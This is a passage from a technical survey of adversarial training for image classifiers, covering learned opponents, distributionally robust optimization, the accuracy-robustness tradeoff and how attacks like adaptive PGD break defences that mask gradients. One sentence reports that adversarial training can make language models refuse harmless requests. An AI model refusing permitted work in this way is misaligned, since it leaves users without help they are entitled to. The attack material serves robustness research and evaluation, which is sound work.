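Without the entropy term, the optimal distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, so this term, weighted by λ, favours varied perturbations. Perturbations from the learned distributions were on average 1.95 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts.

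Dong and colleagues tried three kinds of distribution. The first draws a Gaussian number u for each pixel value and sets the change to ε · tanh(u), which always stays within the limit. The program fits the means and standard deviations separately for each image, using seven gradient steps with five random samples per step. This made training nearly five times slower than PGD training. The second trains a generator to output the means and standard deviations. The third feeds random numbers into the generator along with the image, so the distribution need not be Gaussian. Both generators also receive two input gradients, one at the original image and one at its FGSM example. Training with the generators was nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

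The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The last column comes from a larger network and a better training recipe that included early stopping:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | 100-step PGD, better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.9% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| Distribution fitted to each image | 86.9% | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Generator, Gaussian | 87.8% | 51.3% | 54.6% |
| Generator with random input | 88.0% | 51.2% | 54.4% |

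The new methods improved on PGD training by about two points with the original recipe but by less than one point with the better one. With the original recipe, PGD-trained models classified 48.3% of images correctly under all six white-box attacks, compared with 49.8% to 50.6% for the new methods. These attacks did not include AutoAttack. The generators' main advantage is therefore speed, since robustness is about the same.

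Dong and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method of Jiang and colleagues, but could not match the published numbers. Under Dong's training settings, Jiang's method reached 47.1% accuracy against 100-step PGD, lower than ordinary PGD training. It used the same generator design as Dong's method but learned only one perturbation per image, so more varied perturbations may have helped Dong's method.

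### A language model as the second player

The opponent can also be a generative model of the whole dataset. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used a language model that assigns a probability q(x, y) to each text x and label y. Its training works as follows:

1. Fit a language model q₀ to the training data, and start the opponent as a copy of it.
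2. Multiply the classifier's loss on each training example by q(x, y)/q₀(x, y), and update the classifier.
3. Update the opponent by training it on the same examples, with weights proportional to exp(loss/τ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The opponent could generate text, but the classifier trains only on real examples, so a poor language model cannot add nonsense to its training data. The temperature τ controls how strongly the opponent favours high losses. At the paper's usual setting of 0.01, an example whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times as much weight in step 3.

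A language model that raises the probability of one sentence tends to raise it for similar sentences too, so singling out one mislabelled example is harder than with freely chosen weights. This gives the uncertainty set some of the structure that Hu and colleagues wanted, without requiring group labels.

To test the method, Michel and colleagues added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative film reviews in a dataset and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier could then do well on average by looking for the added word. They also trained classifiers to recognise toxic language in two sets of tweets, with groups defined by the label and the dialect of English. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

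| Method | Film reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2% | 53.2% | 19.6% |
| Separate weights with a KL limit | 28.1% | 54.1% | 17.5% |
| Language model as opponent | 35.0% | 69.1% | 30.3% |
| Group DRO with group labels | 67.7% | 74.5% | 55.2% |

The language model did best among the methods without group labels. On the film reviews, however, it lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 84.2%, while separate weights lowered it only to 92.5%. The language model's worst-group accuracy on the reviews also varied a lot between runs. The results on tweets are more convincing, because average accuracy stayed about the same on the smaller set and fell by less than two points on the larger one.

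Group labels in the validation data helped even ordinary training (ERM). On the larger set of tweets, using these labels to choose the stopping point and settings raised ERM to 34.1%, more than the language model had achieved without any labels. With the same labels, the language model reached 47.6%. This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' finding that group labels are especially valuable for choosing between models.

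Michel and colleagues had to change the original game considerably to make it trainable. In a small two-dimensional test, simultaneous gradient steps on the unmodified objective always diverged. The final classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 49.9%, about the same as ERM. An approximate KL limit raised this to 58.4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 9.3 points. The update in step 3 raised it to 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

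### Distributional robustness and discriminator penalties

A discriminator can also define the uncertainty set in DRO. Let F be a set of functions that score samples. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in average score that any function in F can produce. If F is the set of functions with slope at most 1, this distance is the Wasserstein distance W₁, and the function that produces the largest difference is the critic of a Wasserstein GAN.

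Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, proved that, for any such distance,

worst expected loss within ε = ordinary expected loss + penalty

The penalty is at most ε times a measure of the loss function's complexity, which for W₁ is the steepest slope of the loss. This bound can be loose, for example when the loss is t + sin 2t, the data are normally distributed around zero and ε = 1. The bound is then 3, but splitting the loss into t and sin 2t shows that the penalty is at most 2. Husain proved that the bound is exact only if the loss function is also the best solution to a penalised discriminator problem, in which it separates the data from some other distribution.

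Husain also proves that if the real data distribution shifts by at most ε, the GAN objective rises by at most ε times the complexity of the most complex discriminator allowed. For a Wasserstein GAN, this follows from the triangle inequality. If the generator is within 0.3 of the original data and the data shift by 0.1, the generator is within 0.4 of the new data. Penalising the discriminator's gradient can therefore help with robustness as well as stability, but limiting the discriminator also makes it less able to distinguish real samples from generated ones. The guarantee covers how well a generator fits shifted data, so it does not show that GAN training makes a separate classifier resist adversarial examples.

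### Learned opponents compared with a new search

A generator uses the same weights for every input, while PGD can find a separate perturbation for each one. Therefore, even the best generator cannot cause a higher average loss than the true worst-case perturbations. A low loss against the generator may mean that the classifier is robust, or only that the generator is weak.

Dong and colleagues measured this gap by training new generators against finished CIFAR-10 classifiers. An ordinary classifier had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 9.2% and 9.8% under the two generators. The difference was much smaller for a PGD-trained classifier, which had 50.0% accuracy under PGD and about 50.4% under the generators. They suspect that a generator of limited size cannot learn suitable perturbations for every input. A slightly weaker but faster opponent can be a reasonable choice in training, but in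 testing it makes a classifier look safer than it is.

Some methods still search for adversarial examples but use a trained network for part of the search. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) uses a recurrent network to choose the attack's steps, and reports robust accuracy one to two percentage points higher than with conventional adversarial training. The convex-function network of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues produced a larger gain, but training with it was much slower than PGD training, whereas training with a learned opponent is usually faster.

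For small changes to images, PGD is hard to replace because gradients are available and each search is short. A learned opponent has a clearer advantage when the changes are hard to make in small steps. A word, for instance, cannot change by a few thousandths as a pixel value can, which is one reason researchers also train language models to attack other language models.

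## The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. As Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, a self-driving car encounters ordinary street signs far more often than doctored ones, so its designers may give up robustness if it makes the car worse at reading ordinary signs. Similarly, adversarial training can make language models refuse harmless requests.

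### How large the loss is

In July 2026 Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. One comparison used the best ordinary model on each dataset, and another used an ordinary model with the same architecture or a similar one. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
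|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These averages go back to models from 2018, and newer models do better. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking, the ten most robust models average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary models. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.9%, which is 13.1 points below. Only part of each gap comes from adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have quite different architectures.

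Matching architectures should isolate the effect of adversarial training, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 models. The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points looks too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% clean accuracy, and Bunzel gives its gap as 20.2 points, which implies an ordinary baseline of 95.3%. That is the same network's baseline on CIFAR-10. A similar ordinary network reaches only about 81% on CIFAR-100, so the 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more believable.

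About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also learned from extra data, which can hide some of the loss. Two other papers compare ordinary and robust training with the same network and the same data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, used ResNet-18. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, used a wider network, with and without 500,000 unlabelled images. Clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

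| Network and data | Ordinary training | PGD training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 83.8% | 11.0 points |
| Wider network | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 points |
| Wider network, extra unlabelled images | 96.4% | 91.8% | 4.6 points |

The loss is therefore real, but its size varies a lot with the network and the data. Whether it could reach zero depends on why it occurs.

### A case where the loss is unavoidable

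Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. A fair coin decides the label y, which is +1 or −1. Each input has one fairly reliable feature and d weak ones:

- The reliable feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

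Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is much more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An ℓ∞ opponent with ε = 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when it is −1. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite class, and averaging them gives the correct label only 0.1% of the time. The opponent can barely affect the reliable feature, because its two values are 2 apart.

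The theorem covers every classifier, including ones that combine both kinds of feature. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Counting 100 typical examples shows where this number comes from:

1. The reliable feature is wrong in 5 of the 100 examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most one mistake, so it gets at least 4 of those 5 right.
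2. When the two kinds of feature disagree, the classifier must therefore follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time.
3. The opponent reverses the weak features in all 100 examples. In the 95 where the reliable feature is right, the classifier now sees a disagreement and follows the weak features at least 80% of the time.
4. It gets at most 20% of those 95 right, or 19. The other 5 examples cannot raise the total, because any correct answers there would require the classifier to make more mistakes on clean inputs.

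In this example, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% for both, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarially training a linear model produces this classifier. Training the same model normally gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy.

As in the alternating-interval example from the TRADES paper, the conflict is in the data distribution, so more training examples cannot remove it. But the theorem assumes that the opponent can completely reverse the weak features, and that the input has no other robust feature that indicates when the reliable one is wrong. Real images may have such features, which a classifier could use to correct those mistakes.

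### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same two kinds of feature in real images. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · f(x) > 0

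It is robustly useful if it still does so after the opponent's worst change:

average of [ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the example above, the opponent can reduce the usefulness of the reliable feature from 0.90 to 0.84 and that of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both lower the loss. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, and clean accuracy falls if no equally useful features can replace them.

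In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the two images produced nearly the same last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Ordinary training on these adjusted images produced a classifier with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. When they made the images with an ordinarily trained network instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

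Another experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, and then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". A network trained on it still classified normal test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, which may also explain why adversarial examples often fool several networks.

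These experiments are good evidence that useful non-robust features exist, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built adversarial examples without using such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. If some adversarial examples are bugs, removing them would not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

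### The distance between classes

Yang and colleagues argue that the loss is not inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance within the training set | Twice the usual radius (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
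| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |

Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. All the distances exceed 2ε once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are removed from Restricted ImageNet and SVHN.

If any two classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An input that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its assigned class doesn't change. The classifier's underlying scores also change slowly with the input, which suggests that robust training should aim for such smooth functions.

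The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class, including images nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only existing datasets. They also note that Tsipras and colleagues' data are not separated, because Gaussian noise can take any value.

However, a finite sample of those data would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples almost always differ by a lot in at least one of them. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 4 apart, compared with 2ε = 0.12, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on such data. Large ℓ∞ distances between images are therefore weak evidence that accuracy and robustness don't conflict.

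Human vision is a better reason to doubt that large losses of accuracy are unavoidable. People recognise most images after changes of 8/255, although Bartoldson and colleagues found that they fail on some. This suggests that a classifier could be much more robust than current ones and still be accurate, but not that it could match the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

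Yang and colleagues also found that robust networks generalise badly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% accurate on clean training images but 83.5% accurate on clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped in some cases. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. A network trained normally with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so the remaining loss was 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by less than one point. These networks had overfitted heavily, and early stopping might have produced some of the same gain.

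### When the problem is too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues show that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every added example has the correct label. They study noiseless linear regression with more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training picks the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

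Suppose a linear model has three weights, and the true values of the first two are 1 and 0. Training chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The only training example, (0, 0, 1), determines the third weight but not the first two, so training sets those two to 0. Adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) forces the first two weights to sum to 1, so training sets each to 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5.

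Whether this helps depends on how much the coordinates vary in new data. If the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. If both have variance 1, the error falls to 0.5. The problem disappears when there are enough varied examples to determine all the weights.

In a second example, the true function is a staircase. Ordinary training on a few points gives a straight line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. Training on slightly shifted copies of the points forces the curve to be flat around each of them, as the staircase is, but a smooth curve that does this can miss the overall trend and have large errors further away.

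This explanation predicts that the loss of accuracy shrinks as training data grow, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only when they added more. The two results need not conflict, because in Chen and colleagues' models, mentioned earlier, the gap first grows and then shrinks with more data.

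Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues used, follows from the same analysis. In the staircase example, the ordinary model's labels for extra inputs pull the curve back towards the straight line between the training points. For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting model has no higher clean error than the ordinary one, and that attacks do not raise its error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

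On CIFAR-10, with the 500,000 unlabelled images, self-training improved both kinds of accuracy. Robust accuracy here is under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training method | Clean, labelled images only | Robust, labelled images only | Clean, with self-training | Robust, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

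At least part of the loss on CIFAR-10 therefore came from too little data. The 4.6 points that remain for PGD training could also come from too little data, or from non-robust features or imperfect training. The experiments cannot separate these causes.

The loss also depends on which changes the opponent may make to the input. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and with self-training it reached 95.8%. A tilted picture of a dog is still a plausible picture of one, so learning to resist such changes also helps on ordinary images.

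### Mixing two models

Developers can combine the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one instead of training one network to handle both clean and adversarial inputs. Suppose the robust classifier counts for 60% of the final probabilities and the ordinary one for 40%. On a clean image, the robust classifier might wrongly favour another class and give the correct one only 45%, while the ordinary classifier gives the correct class 99%. The combined probability of the correct class is about 67%, so the mixture classifies the image correctly.

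Under attack, the ordinary classifier may give the correct class a probability of 0%. If the robust classifier gives it 90%, a mixture with 60% of its weight on the robust classifier gives it 54%, which is more than half, so it is still correct. If the robust classifier gives it only 80%, the mixture gives it 48% and can be wrong. A mixture therefore keeps the robustness only where the robust classifier is confident.

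MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, mixes the outputs of two classifiers nonlinearly. It needs no additional training, but both classifiers must run on every input. In Bunzel's comparison, it lost the least clean accuracy of any ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10, scoring 95.2%, 4.3 points below the best ordinary model.

### Weaker attacks near the decision boundary

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) vary the strength of the attack between training images. They single out boundary samples, which the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation of 0.8/255. Weakening the attack on these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, while doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary samples mostly complicate the decision boundary without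 teaching the network anything that generalises to new images.

Their method combines these weaker attacks with a consistency term. The program makes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both and blends the two attacked images. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blended image matches a blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

| Network and dataset | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack | New method, clean | New method, AutoAttack |
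|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 46.7% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| Wider network, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 51.0% | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.6% | 25.0% | 58.5% | 25.7% |

Both accuracies went up or stayed level, which is unusual. But an earlier consistency method had already reached 83.4% and 47.7% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the new method added only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results vary between runs. Most of the 11-point loss for this network remains.

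### Resisting most perturbations instead of all

A network is worst-case robust on an input only if no permitted perturbation changes its answer. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the answer stays correct under a random perturbation. If 2 out of 1,000 random perturbations fool the network, its probabilistic robustness on that input is 99.8%, but it is not worst-case robust. The probabilistic standard is looser, and makes sense for sensor noise or other disturbances that nobody chose deliberately.

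The PRBench study compares training methods by both standards, using 229 models. These are some of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform random perturbations of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12 per pixel:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
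| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

KL-PGD attacks each image as TRADES does but trains on the attacked image with ordinary cross-entropy. Its clean accuracy is 3.7 points higher than that of PGD training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.6 points lower. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. It took about five times as long per epoch as PGD training.

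Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and that there may be little practical need for methods designed specifically for it. But they calculate probabilistic robustness only over images that the network already classifies correctly, which leaves out the loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness gives a rough success rate over all images. At a radius of 0.03, this rate is 93% for uniform noise training and 84% for PGD training. At 0.12, Gaussian noise training and PGD training both give about 80%. If random disturbances are the only concern, noise training is clearly better at the smaller radius and takes far less computation. PGD training is worth the lost accuracy and extra computation when someone may search for the worst perturbation.

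In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) place less emphasis on the worst case during training. They sample adversarial examples by combining gradient steps with random noise, then give slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. Compared with PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose only slightly, from 82.0% to 82.4%. Probabilistic robustness at the largest perturbation scale rose from 77.0% to 80.6%, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%.

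The sampling accounts for most of this change, since probabilistic robustness was already 79.8% without the weighting. The suggested weighting is also very mild, as an example whose loss is 5 higher than another's gets only 0.5% less weight. Relaxing the worst case this way greatly reduced robustness to attack and recovered almost none of the lost clean accuracy.

### Uneven losses across classes

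The drop in average accuracy can be much smaller than the drop in a single class. An average drop of 8 percentage points over ten classes could mean 5 points in nine of them and 35 in the tenth. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites research finding that the accuracy and robustness of adversarially trained models vary markedly across classes. One study in the survey adjusted each class's weight in the loss during training to reduce this variation, but overall performance suffered.

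Group DRO addresses much the same problem when it tries to improve worst-group accuracy. A developer who cares about a particular class, such as pedestrians, should therefore measure clean and robust accuracy separately for that class.

### Better features for other tasks

A robust model can be worse at its original task and still be a better starting point for another one. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet and adapted them to 12 other image datasets. In the fixed-feature setting, they kept the network's weights and trained only a linear classifier on its last-layer features. In the full-network setting, they continued training all the weights. The accuracies below are on clean images:

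| New dataset | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full network, ordinary | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, robust networks did at least as well as standard networks on all 12 datasets, though more than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. With full training, which usually gives higher accuracy, the average gain was less than one point. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in photographs.

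A robust network can transfer better even when it is much less accurate on ImageNet itself. One architecture had 73.7% ImageNet accuracy with ordinary training and 56.8% with robust training at an ℓ2 radius of 3. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the robust version reached 97.3% and the ordinary one 96.1%. Among robust networks trained with the same radius, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues therefore suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately, even though increasing one tends to reduce the other.

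The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect that the best radius depends on how fine the details that distinguish the classes are. If two classes differ only by a small change in one pixel, a network trained to ignore changes of that size cannot tell them apart. When they removed fine detail by shrinking all the images to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarging them again, the effect of the radius became much more similar across datasets.

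## How robustness is tested and how it is overestimated

Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies all 100 test images correctly, but permitted changes to 60 of them would fool it. Its true robust accuracy is 40%, but an attack that succeeds on only 25 images gives 75%. Published figures have mostly fallen when other researchers retested the networks with stronger attacks.

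### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless. This is called gradient masking if adversarial examples still exist. For example, a program might round every pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced brightness levels before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the levels are 17/255 apart, so changing each pixel by 8/255, up or down, can still move nearly all of them to a different level.

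Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence's design can cause this, and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because of a step such as rounding. The attacker runs the network as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Since rounding barely changes its input, the attacker can simply pretend it does nothing.
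- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as running a network repeatedly to clean up an image. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the whole loop.

They also listed five warning signs. Each is a result that should not occur if the gradient attack is working properly:

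- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

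Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs miss some cases of masking, especially in defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list of signs might be incomplete.

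### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof that they did. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the radius each defence was meant to withstand. They reduced four of the seven to 0% accuracy.

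The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The first trained on adversarial examples made for an earlier network, and kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.015, about half the usual one. The second, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% at the usual radius. The attacks did not reduce its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had reported. They had also checked for all five signs in their original experiments.

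Adversarial training can produce misleading results if its loss or attack is poorly chosen. Adversarial logit pairing, which Harini Kannan and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a penalty for differences between a network's scores on clean and attacked images. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reduced the released network's accuracy under attack to 0.6%.

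The new attack was ordinary PGD with more steps. Kannan and colleagues' evaluation code used 20 steps, and increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000. Around some images the loss surface was bumpier than that of an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to find the adversarial examples that existed. The original test was also fairly easy to pass, because the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class, chosen at random. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

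Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their figures came from different, unreleased networks. The 0.6% therefore does not directly refute the 27.9%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) found that the method may provide some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than reported. Two variants that needed less computation only made adversarial examples harder to find.

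### Thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to break. Hardly any defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from this later period and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The original tests of these defences often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

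One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps. Its developers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed them out by averaging gradients at about 20,000 random points around the image before each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. PGD training alone would have produced a far more robust network. The same gradient masking probably weakened the attack used for training, in which case the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

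Another defence rejected inputs whose scores changed too much when it added random noise. In the original tests, it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Those examples were easy to spot because PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence in the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and for which the network's answer stayed the same under noise. These images fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected none of them.

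A third defence was so random that it misclassified some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

The 13 defences are not a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the developers of all but one agreed that the attack worked. Most of the successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences.

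### Masked gradients in TRADES

TRADES uses a penalty much like that of logit pairing, but researchers continued to trust it as a standard baseline. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it sometimes masks gradients as well. They trained two CIFAR-100 networks with the same settings and different random seeds:

| Attack | Normal run | Inflated run |
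|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack (black-box random search) | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who used only PGD would have kept the worse network. The failure also recurred across seeds. Li and colleagues counted a run as inflated if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 1, all ten runs were inflated at every batch size they tried. With β = 3, all ten were inflated with minibatches of 128 images, seven with 256 and none with 512. With β = 6, only one run in 30 was inflated. High learning rates also made inflation more likely.

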